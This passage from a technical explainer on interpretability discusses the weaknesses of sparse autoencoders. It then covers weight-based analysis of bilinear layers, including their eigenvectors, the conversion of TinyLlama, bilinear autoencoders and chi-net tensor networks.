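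An autoencoder can still cover the circle by giving each day its own latent. Every latent would be easy to label and the reconstruction could be exact. But the dictionary would list the days as seven unrelated items, without showing that Tuesday is next to Monday or that a rotation connects them.

The same thing can happen with a quantity that varies smoothly. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a LessWrong post written at Apollo Research, notes that an autoencoder trained on activations from the very start of GPT-2 Small finds latents for short stretches of a curve that encodes each token's position in the text. In the post's hypothetical example, an autoencoder might divide a similar curve in ten dimensions into 500 short segments, while the network uses 100 directions, spaced closely where precision matters and widely elsewhere. Both sets of directions would describe the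 same curve, but few of them would coincide.

A circle in the activations does not by itself prove that the network uses it, because the circle might only reflect how weekdays occur in text. To test this, someone would have to rotate the activation and check whether the network's answer moves to the next day.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

Readable latents and accurate reconstructions are good evidence that a dictionary is sound only if a bad dictionary would lack them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two ways.

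They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, did about as badly. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the features were recoverable. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. An autoencoder can evidently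 reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they had restricted. In one version they froze the decoder directions at random values, drawn to match the overall spread of the real activations. In another they froze the encoder, so chance determined which inputs each latent responded to. In a milder version they let the decoder learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The main tests used activations from Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time.

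Besides reconstruction, they scored each dictionary on three tasks. For readability, one language model described 200 latents and another used the descriptions to predict which sentences would activate them. For probing, a classifier had to detect a concept such as sentiment from the single most useful latent, where guessing gives 0.50. For causal editing, they copied the values of selected latents from one token to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

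| BatchTopK dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder whose decoder was kept near its random start scored 0.88 on readability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, and that current metrics are not enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

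"Match" overstates these results, because no single baseline does well on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing. In the paper's own significance tests, the fully trained version does better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The best baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So these latents could have learned to align substantially with real features, even though none could match one exactly.

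The narrower point that the absolute scores mean little still holds. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, almost any concept will correlate with one of them by chance, which is how a dictionary of frozen random directions scores 0.69 on probing. Earlier work had already found that trained and random transformers get similar readability scores.

When Korznikov and colleagues probed with five latents, the best baselines were still only 3–8% behind, which weakens the objection that latents carry meaning in groups rather than one by one. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves, and they did not test transcoders.

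### The most active latents are less clean than average

An average readability score can also hide where the unreadable latents are. Zhang and Wang point out that a few latents account for much of the total activation. Even in dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten that are active most often typically supply about 8% of the activation on a given input. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total,

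$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

and average this over many inputs. Then they compare the top quarter of latents by dominance with the rest.

Zhang and Wang also changed how to score readability, because a flawed label can easily pass a common method by accident. Suppose a latent responds only to mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. A random sample of text will probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" then correctly predicts that the latent is inactive on every sentence in the sample, so it gets a perfect score even though it omits Los Angeles. They instead show a language model three passages on which the latent has low, medium and high activation and ask it to rank them using only the latent's description. Random guessing would produce the right order one time in six.

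Across more than 600 autoencoders, the language model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The difference depended on the type of autoencoder. For BatchTopK, accuracy rose steadily from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders showed no significant difference, possibly because they used many more latents at a time. The pattern also appeared in artificial data with known concepts, where no language model did the judging.

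Dominant latents were also more often near-duplicates. In the typical dictionary, a latent in the top quarter had 1.64 times the average number of partners with almost the same decoder direction. In one such pair, from a dictionary for the small open model Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "my" and "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the probability of the same test word by a similar amount.

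Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. A circuit diagram would show two separate causes, one for each context, even though the network seems to have a single direction with one effect.

An average gap of 2.3 points is small, and 35% of the autoencoders didn't show it. The descriptions and rankings both come from language models, which can be wrong. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures a latent's share of the dictionary's activation, not its effect on the output. A very active latent could have no effect on later layers. It is still sensible to check latents individually before building an explanation on a handful of them, because those latents are likely to be dominant and the average score is a poor guide to dominant latents.

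### Structure in the data or structure in the network

The Apollo post gives a general reason to expect trouble. It distinguishes features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which make the network's whole chain of computation as simple as possible. Researchers want features of the model, but an autoencoder is trained to find features of the activations, and some of these, like the "summer" direction in the ice-cream example, are not features of the model.

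The post adds a cause unrelated to the data. Its example is a layer that uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. Later layers use only one direction in that ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that roughly equals $x^2$. The other nine directions are by-products of the calculation, and nothing in the activations distinguishes them from the one that later layers use.

Suppose, for example, that two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the next layer reads their sum, $|x|$. The activations are (3, 0) when $x = 3$ and (0, 3) when $x = -3$. An autoencoder would find two sparse latents that are easy to interpret, "positive" and "negative". But the next layer uses only the direction (1, 1), along which $x = 3$ and $x = -3$ give the same value, so it discards the distinction that the latents represent.

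In a large network, thousands of such calculations would overlap. The post describes a hypothetical network in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons used for each function. The by-products would still cluster around real tasks, so they might look meaningful to someone reading the text that activates them. Only their tangled connections to the next layer would suggest that something was wrong.

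One reader of the post thought its examples were good but did not justify its title, since a layer's activation contains everything the network needs from that point on and is a natural place to start. The response was that the post indeed had no conclusive argument, which is why its title includes the word "may".

Another reader argued that it hardly matters whether a dictionary contains "red square" or "red" and "square", because the network doesn't use human concepts and any dictionary is a translation. The reader added that if "red square" and "red circle" cover every red thing, their effects on later layers add up to the effect of "red". The reply was that the same defence would work for single neurons. Neurons represent the activations perfectly, and every feature of the network is some combination of them, so the whole task is to work out which combinations the network uses. The reader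 answered that even a wrongly broken-down list of the concepts a network represents would be a big advance on a list of neuron values.

I think the reply about neurons is the stronger argument about what the network's parts are, but the reader is right about usefulness.

Sparsity doesn't show which description the network uses either. With one colour and one shape at a time, the combined dictionary uses one latent and the separate one uses two. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, in every combination, the combined dictionary would need nine latents and the separate one six. A well-tuned autoencoder would learn the sparser dictionary in each case, even if the network used the other description.

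The most direct reply is to change the activation along a direction and see what happens to the output. The output should change as the direction's label predicts if the direction is a real feature, and should stay the same if it is an accident of the data. One commenter argued that a reliable check on finished dictionaries would also let researchers compare methods and improve them, even if no method found only the network's own features at the first attempt.

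Such tests can rule out directions that the network ignores, but a direction that is merely close to a real feature can also pass, because it too will have an effect. It is hard to know how large an effect the exact feature should have. In Pythia-160M, the latents for "the" and for possessives had nearly the same effect, so the intervention could not show whether they were two parts or one. The dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues kept near its random initialization did as well on causal editing as the fully trained one.

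An intervention can even succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that replacing part of an activation may change the output as intended and still give a misleading picture of the mechanism. Suppose one neuron is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. A second neuron would push the model towards plural verbs, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. The plural activation is therefore (1, 0) and the singular one is (0, 0). If we give the singular activation the plural one's component along the diagonal between the two neurons, it becomes (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron is now active, so the model produces a plural verb, although it normally chooses its verbs by some other route.

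Information from outside a single layer can help. In the squaring example, a commenter noted that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations always points along the one direction that matters. A reply on the post's behalf agreed and added that gradients contain information about how later layers use the activations, which an autoencoder lacks. Transcoders use some of this information because they have to predict what a layer does. But a transcoder for the absolute value would still need one latent for positive numbers and one for negative, and a transcoder for a layer that only rotates its input would carry over any accidental pattern in the data. The post acknowledges that ordinary transcoders have these problems too. Its most radical suggestion is to decompose the weights directly instead of the activations, an approach that researchers have since compared with sparse dictionaries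 on the same model.

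## One bilinear layer as a single object

The weights of an ordinary MLP layer are hard to take apart because of the nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output by 1 if $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, but does nothing if $x_1$ is much smaller. The weights 1 and −1 alone therefore don't determine how much $x_1$ contributes. In a layer with many inputs, the contribution of each one depends on all the others. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) points out that the only general way to tell which neurons the ReLU leaves active is to run the input through the layer, which is circular for somebody trying to explain the layer.

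Sharkey suggested studying bilinear layers instead. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the same input element by element, then projects the result down:

$$y = P\,\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A hidden neuron whose row of $W$ is (1, 0) and whose row of $V$ is (0, 1) computes $x_1 x_2$. The layer is nonlinear, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but its only nonlinearity is multiplication.

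Bilinear layers are similar to the gated layers in most current language models, which also multiply two maps of the input but first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. In a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer, which Sharkey cites, transformers of about 120 million parameters did at least as well with bilinear layers as with ReLU layers, and only slightly worse than with SwiGLU, the gated layer that most competitive open models use.

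### From two matrices to one tensor

To describe the layer as a whole, we can multiply out the brackets. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are row $a$ of $W$ and $V$, the value of hidden neuron $a$ is

$$(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\, x_i x_j$$

The projection $P$ then adds up the neurons, so output $k$ of the layer is

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} b_{kij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad b_{kij} = \sum_a p_{ka}\, w_{ai}\, v_{aj}$$

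The numbers $b_{kij}$ form a tensor with three indices, one for the output and two for the pair of inputs. Each entry measures how strongly inputs $i$ and $j$ together drive output $k$, and it stays the same whatever values the inputs take. Individual neurons no longer appear in the description because each entry is a sum over $a$.

Nobody has to write out this tensor in full. For a 512-dimensional residual stream, it would have 134 million entries, while the three weight matrices of a layer with 2,048 hidden neurons have about 3 million in total.

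We can describe the inputs with any directions, including latents from a sparse autoencoder. If the input is a sum of directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, the output is a sum over pairs, and each pair contributes $f_i f_j$ times a fixed number. Sharkey calls this additive pairwise nonlinearity and contrasts it with the ReLU layer, where no such sum exists. With 100 active features there are many pairs, but we can study each one separately and add up the results.

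Sharkey also hoped that this would help with superposition. A network might represent far more features than anyone could list. But if it builds them from a smaller set of simple features, we could understand the rule for building them, much as we can understand a program without listing its possible inputs. The note contains no experiments, and Sharkey concedes that the choice of directions will always be somewhat arbitrary.

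### The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. They begin by choosing an output direction $u$, such as the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5. If we weight the tensor's outputs by $u$ and add them up, only the two input indices remain. The result is a matrix $Q$, the interaction matrix for that direction:

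$$u \cdot y = x^{T} Q\, x = \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

Only the symmetric part of $Q$ affects the output. The entry $q_{12}$ multiplies $x_1 x_2$ and the entry $q_{21}$ multiplies $x_2 x_1$, which is the same number, so only the sum of the two entries matters. We can therefore replace both entries in each such pair with their average, which makes $Q$ symmetric without changing the output. This discards the antisymmetric part, $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(Q - Q^T)$, which contributes zero because $x^T A x$ equals its own negative.

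A symmetric matrix has a convenient property. It has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. If $q_i$ is an eigenvector of length 1 and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue (the stretching factor), then

$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i q_i^{T} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad u \cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2$$

The output in the chosen direction is now a sum of separate terms. To compute each term, we measure the input along one eigenvector, square the result and multiply by the eigenvalue. The sum equals the layer's output in that direction exactly, whereas sparse autoencoders leave an error term. If we keep only the $k$ terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, we get the best $k$-term approximation to $Q$.

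Because of the squaring, an eigenvector gives the same term for a pattern $x$ as for its opposite $-x$. Without biases, the whole layer has this symmetry, so it can't compute something as simple as $x_1$ alone. Appending a constant 1 to the input vector fixes this, because the layer can then multiply $x_1$ by 1. Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out biases did no harm in most of their experiments.

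### An exact answer that separates the wrong things

Take the layer that computes $x_1 x_2$. Its symmetric interaction matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). On the input (3, 1), the first term is 4 and the second is −1, and they add up to the correct answer, 3.

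But a person would describe this layer as "multiply the first input by the second". If $x_1$ stood for "the last word was a negation" and $x_2$ for "the context is negative", we would want to keep the two apart and say that the output needs both. The eigendecomposition instead mixes them, giving one term for their sum and another for their difference. It describes the layer as if it had two neurons that each square their input, when it might have a single neuron that multiplies two numbers.

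Looking at one term alone is worse. On the input (1, 0), the layer outputs zero because its two terms, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel. A researcher who looked only at the positive eigenvector would conclude that the first input partly activates the output, but the first input has no effect without the second.

The layer that computes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has a different problem, which is that its eigenvectors are not unique. Its interaction matrix is the identity, so both eigenvalues are 1 and every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. On the input (3, 1) the output is 10, which splits into 9 + 1 along the two axes or 8 + 2 along the diagonals. Both descriptions are exact, and the weights give no reason to prefer either of these pairs of directions, or any other perpendicular pair.

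Exact ties between eigenvalues are rare in trained networks, but near-ties cause almost as much trouble. If we add a tiny interaction, $0.02\, x_1 x_2$, the eigenvalues become 1.01 and 0.99 and the eigenvectors lie along the diagonals. If we instead strengthen $x_2^2$ by 1%, the eigenvectors lie along the axes. The two layers do nearly the same thing, but a researcher comparing their eigenvectors would think they were built differently. The eigenvectors span the same plane in both cases, which matters for the quadratic autoencoders described below.

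### Handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each class has an output direction, so they could compute a set of eigenvectors for each class and display them as images.

Most of the eigenvalues were negligible, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In a model with 512 eigenvectors per digit, the first two positive ones for the digit 5 matched its horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two matched its lower part. The negative ones matched signs that the image is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors were mostly edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

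The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs. Over five runs, the cosine similarity between the top eigenvectors for the same digit was between 0.8 and 0.9, and it was generally higher in larger models. (Two runs of the method on the same network would agree automatically, apart from ties.)

How readable the eigenvectors are depends on training. In models trained without added noise, they put a lot of weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look much more like digits. To fool a model using the overfitted pixels, the researchers built a mask from its eigenvectors without running the model, and limited the mask to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding this mask to an image made the model more likely to misread it as the digit they were targeting,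 and disrupted the model more than masks with shuffled pixels did. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the output rather than just looking plausible.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer. In an existing interpretability challenge, a network had learned to output "true" if an image resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture with black and white swapped. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint. The researchers trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the target picture. The result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well, because a squared inner product nearly measures whether an image resembles a picture or its opposite. The original network was not bilinear, so the method could not have solved the challenge as it was set.

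*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, reports a case that resembles the $x_1 x_2$ problem. The three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to a horizontal line across the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 doesn't, so the two terms probably cancel on 4s. Anybody who labelled the positive eigenvector from its top images would have called it a detector for 4s rather than 1s.

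### A circuit that negates sentiment

Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to get output directions for a language model, which has no short list of classes to supply them. Their main example comes from a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers, then used the tensor to compute how strongly each pair of input latents affects each output latent.

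Layer 4 has two output latents that are active on words such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for negative words like "bad" and "sad". Their directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

The interactions that drive the first latent work like a logical AND. Input latents for negation interact strongly with input latents that favour negative words, but neither kind interacts noticeably with itself. So the layer pushes the prediction towards "good" if the context points towards "bad" and the current word is "not", but either condition alone has little effect.

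The eigenvalues fit this reading. One is 0.62, one is −0.66, and the rest are much smaller. A product of two inputs, $x_1 x_2$, has equal and opposite eigenvalues, so we would expect roughly this spectrum. A sentiment latent alone activates both eigenvectors about equally and the terms cancel, while adding a negation latent strengthens the positive term. The eigenvectors confirm that the circuit is simple, but without the interactions between autoencoder latents it would be hard to see that one input is negation and the other is sentiment.

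With only these two eigenvectors, the predicted activation had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's real activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the latent was active. A correlation of 0.66 explains a little under half of the variance, so the circuit only roughly describes what drives this latent. The researchers say they hand-picked the example, and they did not test it by deleting the two eigenvectors and checking whether the model still negates sentiment.

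They checked whether other latents are as simple. In this model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with an output latent's activation. With two eigenvectors, most latents had a correlation above 0.75. They computed these figures only on inputs where the latent was active, and say correlations on other inputs are generally lower because noise dominates. The figures therefore measure how well the approximation predicts the strength of an active latent, but not how often it wrongly predicts that an inactive latent is active.

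The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder for 16 times as long on the same layer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but only reduced the reconstruction error from 0.17 to 0.15. Longer training may find directions that the layer computes in a simple way. If so, this correlation could help distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones that reconstruct almost as well. Either way, calling the layer simple is a claim about both the layer and the dictionary.

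### What the eigenvectors leave open

The eigendecomposition comes from the weights, but we have to choose an output direction first. Using an autoencoder to find one brings back the dependence on data that weight-based methods were supposed to avoid. We can also compute the eigenvectors for a "summer" direction exactly, and correctly explain how the layer produces it, even if no later layer uses that direction.

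The choice of output direction also changes which eigenvectors appear. In a one-layer model of children's stories, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg looked for the eigenvectors that make the next word "swim". Several were about grammar and would have applied to any verb. They then subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", from the "swim" direction. One eigenvector for this difference responded to animals that live in water, and one with a negative eigenvalue responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, a 2026 follow-up, likewise builds a separate interaction matrix for each task or output direction.

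Instead of choosing an output direction, one can flatten the tensor into a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and use singular value decomposition to find the output directions with the largest overall weights. On MNIST, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues didn't find this clearer than analyzing each digit separately.

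Each output direction has its own eigenvectors, and those for different directions overlap. An input along an eigenvector for the digit 3 can also activate eigenvectors for the digit 8, and the researchers had to correct for this when they built their masks. Ten digits with a few eigenvectors each make a short list, but the autoencoders for the children's story model had 2,048 latents per layer. Even two eigenvectors per latent would give 4,096 vectors in a 512-dimensional space. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, suggests that structure shared between latents could partly resolve feature splitting, but its experiments don't measure this.

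Within one output direction the eigenvectors have the opposite problem, because they have to be perpendicular. Features in superposition are not. Suppose a layer measures its input along each of the three directions in the triangle example, squares the three results and adds them. The interaction matrix is

$$w_1 w_1^{T} + w_2 w_2^{T} + w_3 w_3^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

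This is a multiple of the identity, so any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors. No decomposition of this matrix alone could recover the three original directions, because many other sets of directions add up to the same matrix. To tell these sets apart, we would need other evidence, such as which inputs occur in practice or how the layer computes its other outputs.

Like neurons, eigenvectors can also have several meanings. The top positive eigenvector for "swim" was active after "love to", where a verb fits, and also in sentences about putting on clothes, where the next word might be "swimsuit". Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect this to happen more often when inputs are sparse. If every MNIST digit occupied only one quarter of the image, they say, a single eigenvector could contain four unrelated patterns, one in each quarter, because no image would activate two at once. They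 suggest combining the eigenvectors with dictionary learning. The later paper proposes applying dictionary learning to the tensor itself, so that the parts need not be perpendicular.

### Making an existing model bilinear

Most deployed language models use SwiGLU, so the method doesn't apply to them as they are. However, a SwiGLU layer differs from a bilinear one only in a single function,

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

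Most such models use $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the denominator is always 2, so the function halves its input and the layer is bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used this to convert TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters whose original training used 3 trillion tokens, to bilinear layers. They set $\beta$ to 0 and continued training to let the other weights adjust. Lowering $\beta$ gradually led to the same final loss as setting it to 0 at once.

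| Version of TinyLlama | Further training | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |
| SwiGLU kept | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |

The bilinear versions score better than the original only because the further training used different text from TinyLlama's original training. The fair comparison is with the last row, where the model kept its SwiGLU layers and trained on the same new text. After 500 million tokens, the bilinear model was 0.06 behind and still improving, while the SwiGLU model had stopped improving after 105 million. A second attempt in the later paper trained both versions on 400 million tokens and left a gap of about 0.05.

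So the conversion takes little extra training and loses little accuracy, at least at this size. It is less useful for explaining the original model. The researchers warn that the extra training may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend studying and using the bilinear version itself. They did not report an eigenvector analysis of the converted TinyLlama.

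*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) objects that a bilinear base model is an unconventional choice. It tries to avoid retraining by replacing ordinary MLPs with polynomials, whose quadratic part has the same kind of interaction matrices. Because a ReLU is not a polynomial, the replacement reintroduces approximation error. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) changes the activation function instead and aims to keep the readable eigenvalue structure, but this again requires a model built for the purpose.

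*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider area, counts interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors. It discusses only two substantive methods besides bilinear MLPs. TensorLens writes a whole transformer as one tensor, but that tensor changes with every input, whereas the main attraction of the bilinear version is that its tensor stays fixed. PolySAE adds products of latents to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, so that a compound concept need not be represented as just the sum of its parts.

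### Quadratic latents for curved features

Products can also go into an autoencoder's encoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose latents are products of two measurements of the activation:

$$f_j = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

The aim was to find features that need more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays, which an ordinary autoencoder splits into separate latents. With quadratic latents, one can add $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ to get a combined latent that equals 1 for all seven days and 0 for anything perpendicular to their plane. The two coordinates within the plane then identify the day. The freedom to rotate the basis does no harm here, because any pair of axes that spans the plane will do.

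These autoencoders don't reconstruct the activation $x$ itself. They reconstruct the list of all products $x_i x_j$, which I will call $X$. For an activation with 1,024 entries, $X$ has over a million, which would make training very slow. Dooms and Gauderis avoid writing it out by using the same vectors to encode and decode. If $f$ is the list of latents, the squared error is then

$$\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert^2 = \lVert X \rVert^2 - 2\, f \cdot f + f^{T} K f, \qquad K_{ij} = (l_i \cdot l_j)(r_i \cdot r_j)$$

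Everything on the right involves only the latents and ordinary inner products. The first term is also cheap, because it equals $\lVert x \rVert^4$.

To find curved features, they added a bottleneck that forces the latents to share a smaller space, and looked for groups of latents that the bottleneck combines. They merged up to ten latents from a group into one interaction matrix and used its eigenvectors to choose the three most important dimensions. They then projected real activations onto those dimensions and looked at the shape the activations formed.

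In layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. Other groups, such as one for conjunctions like "because", looked like ordinary linear directions. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and judged that roughly half had some nonlinear structure. They say they cherry-picked the published pictures. One latent they did not select combined words like "global" and "international" with words like "believe" and "feel", probably because the two groups merely share a region of the activation space.

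Dooms and Gauderis say the shapes come purely from weights. These are the autoencoder's weights, which it learned from the language model's activations, so the method can pick up accidental patterns in the data, as other autoencoders can. Dooms and Gauderis leave causal tests to future work, so it is still unknown whether Qwen uses the circle of years in its computations.

The comparison between autoencoders is more informative. When Dooms and Gauderis changed only the random seed, the overall map from $X$ to its reconstruction was more than 99% similar. Individual latents agreed much less. Across autoencoders with different sparsity settings, the best possible matching of latents gave scores of only 0.5 to 0.6. (A perfect match would not score 1 on this measure, since latents overlap within one autoencoder. Compared with itself, an autoencoder scored 0.65 to 0.8.)

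Dooms and Gauderis argue that agreement between whole autoencoders matters more, because any combination of quadratic latents is another quadratic form that we can analyse in the same way. I find this only partly convincing. Two autoencoders that both reconstruct well have to be similar overall, so a high score was likely whatever parts they had learned. A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), gives stronger support at a level between individual latents and the whole autoencoder. It applies the sparsity limit to groups of latents during training, which finds low-dimensional shapes without a separate search for latents that act together. The individual latents still differed, but the input subspaces they covered were stable.

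## Stacks of bilinear layers treated as one tensor

Eigenvectors describe one bilinear layer, but a language model has dozens of layers, each working on the output of those before it. Stacking ReLU layers makes them even harder to describe from their weights, because which neurons are active in the second layer depends on which were active in the first, and the description has to cover every combination. Bilinear layers have no such cases, so we can substitute one layer into the next and get a single formula for both.

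### Why bilinear layers compose

Suppose the first layer computes $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_1 x_2$, and the second layer multiplies them. The output is $x_1^3 x_2$ for every input. In general, if the two layers have tensors $b^{(1)}$ and $b^{(2)}$, substitution gives

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j,l,m} t_{kijlm}\, x_i x_j x_l x_m, \qquad t_{kijlm} = \sum_{a,c} b^{(2)}_{kac}\, b^{(1)}_{aij}\, b^{(1)}_{clm}$$

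The combined tensor $t$ has five indices, one for the output and four for the inputs. Each further layer doubles the number of inputs multiplied together, so $L$ layers give a polynomial of degree $2^L$. If every layer receives a constant 1, a product can use the 1 in place of an input, so the polynomial can contain terms of any degree up to $2^L$. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) add the constant because real problems often depend on low-degree terms, and a network restricted to the highest degree generalises badly.

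The full tensor quickly becomes too large to store. These are the sizes for a width of 768, which is the width of GPT-2 Small:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Indices | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 768³, about 453 million |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 768⁵, about 270 trillion |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 768⁹, about 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,097 | a number with nearly 12,000 digits |

Three such layers, each with 3,072 hidden neurons, have only about 21 million weights in total. Those weights determine all 9 × 10²⁵ entries of the tensor, so the tensor must be extremely redundant.

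### How a tensor network avoids writing the array out

A tensor network is a set of small tensors and a list of which indices to match and sum over. Multiplying two matrices is the simplest case, with one shared index. For a stack of bilinear layers, the tensor network is a tree with the last layer's tensor at the top. Each of that tensor's two input indices connects to a copy of the layer below, whose inputs connect to further copies. Three layers need 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tensors, but the copies within a layer are identical, so a computer stores only three.

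We can answer some questions about the big array using only the small pieces. For example, the four-index array with entries $a_i a_j a_k a_l$, where $a = (1, 2)$, has 16 entries. The sum of their squares is $(1^2 + 2^2)^4 = 625$, which we can compute from just the two numbers in $a$. We can similarly compute the total size of a deep network's tensor, or its overlap with another network's tensor, layer by layer.

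A connection between two tensors in the network is called a bond. Its axes have no special meaning, like the coordinates of the residual stream, so we can choose the directions at each bond. Physicists call this gauge freedom. A good choice might make the network easier to interpret.

In *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) reshape each weight matrix separately into a tensor with many indices and factor it into a tensor network, mainly to make the model smaller. The ordinary nonlinearities between the layers remain, so this doesn't turn the whole model into a single tensor.

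### The chi-net and its algorithm

Dooms and colleagues call their architecture a chi-net, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network". It has an embedding matrix, a stack of bilinear layers with constants, and a final matrix that produces the class scores. Their algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), finds the directions at every bond that matter most to the network's full tensor.

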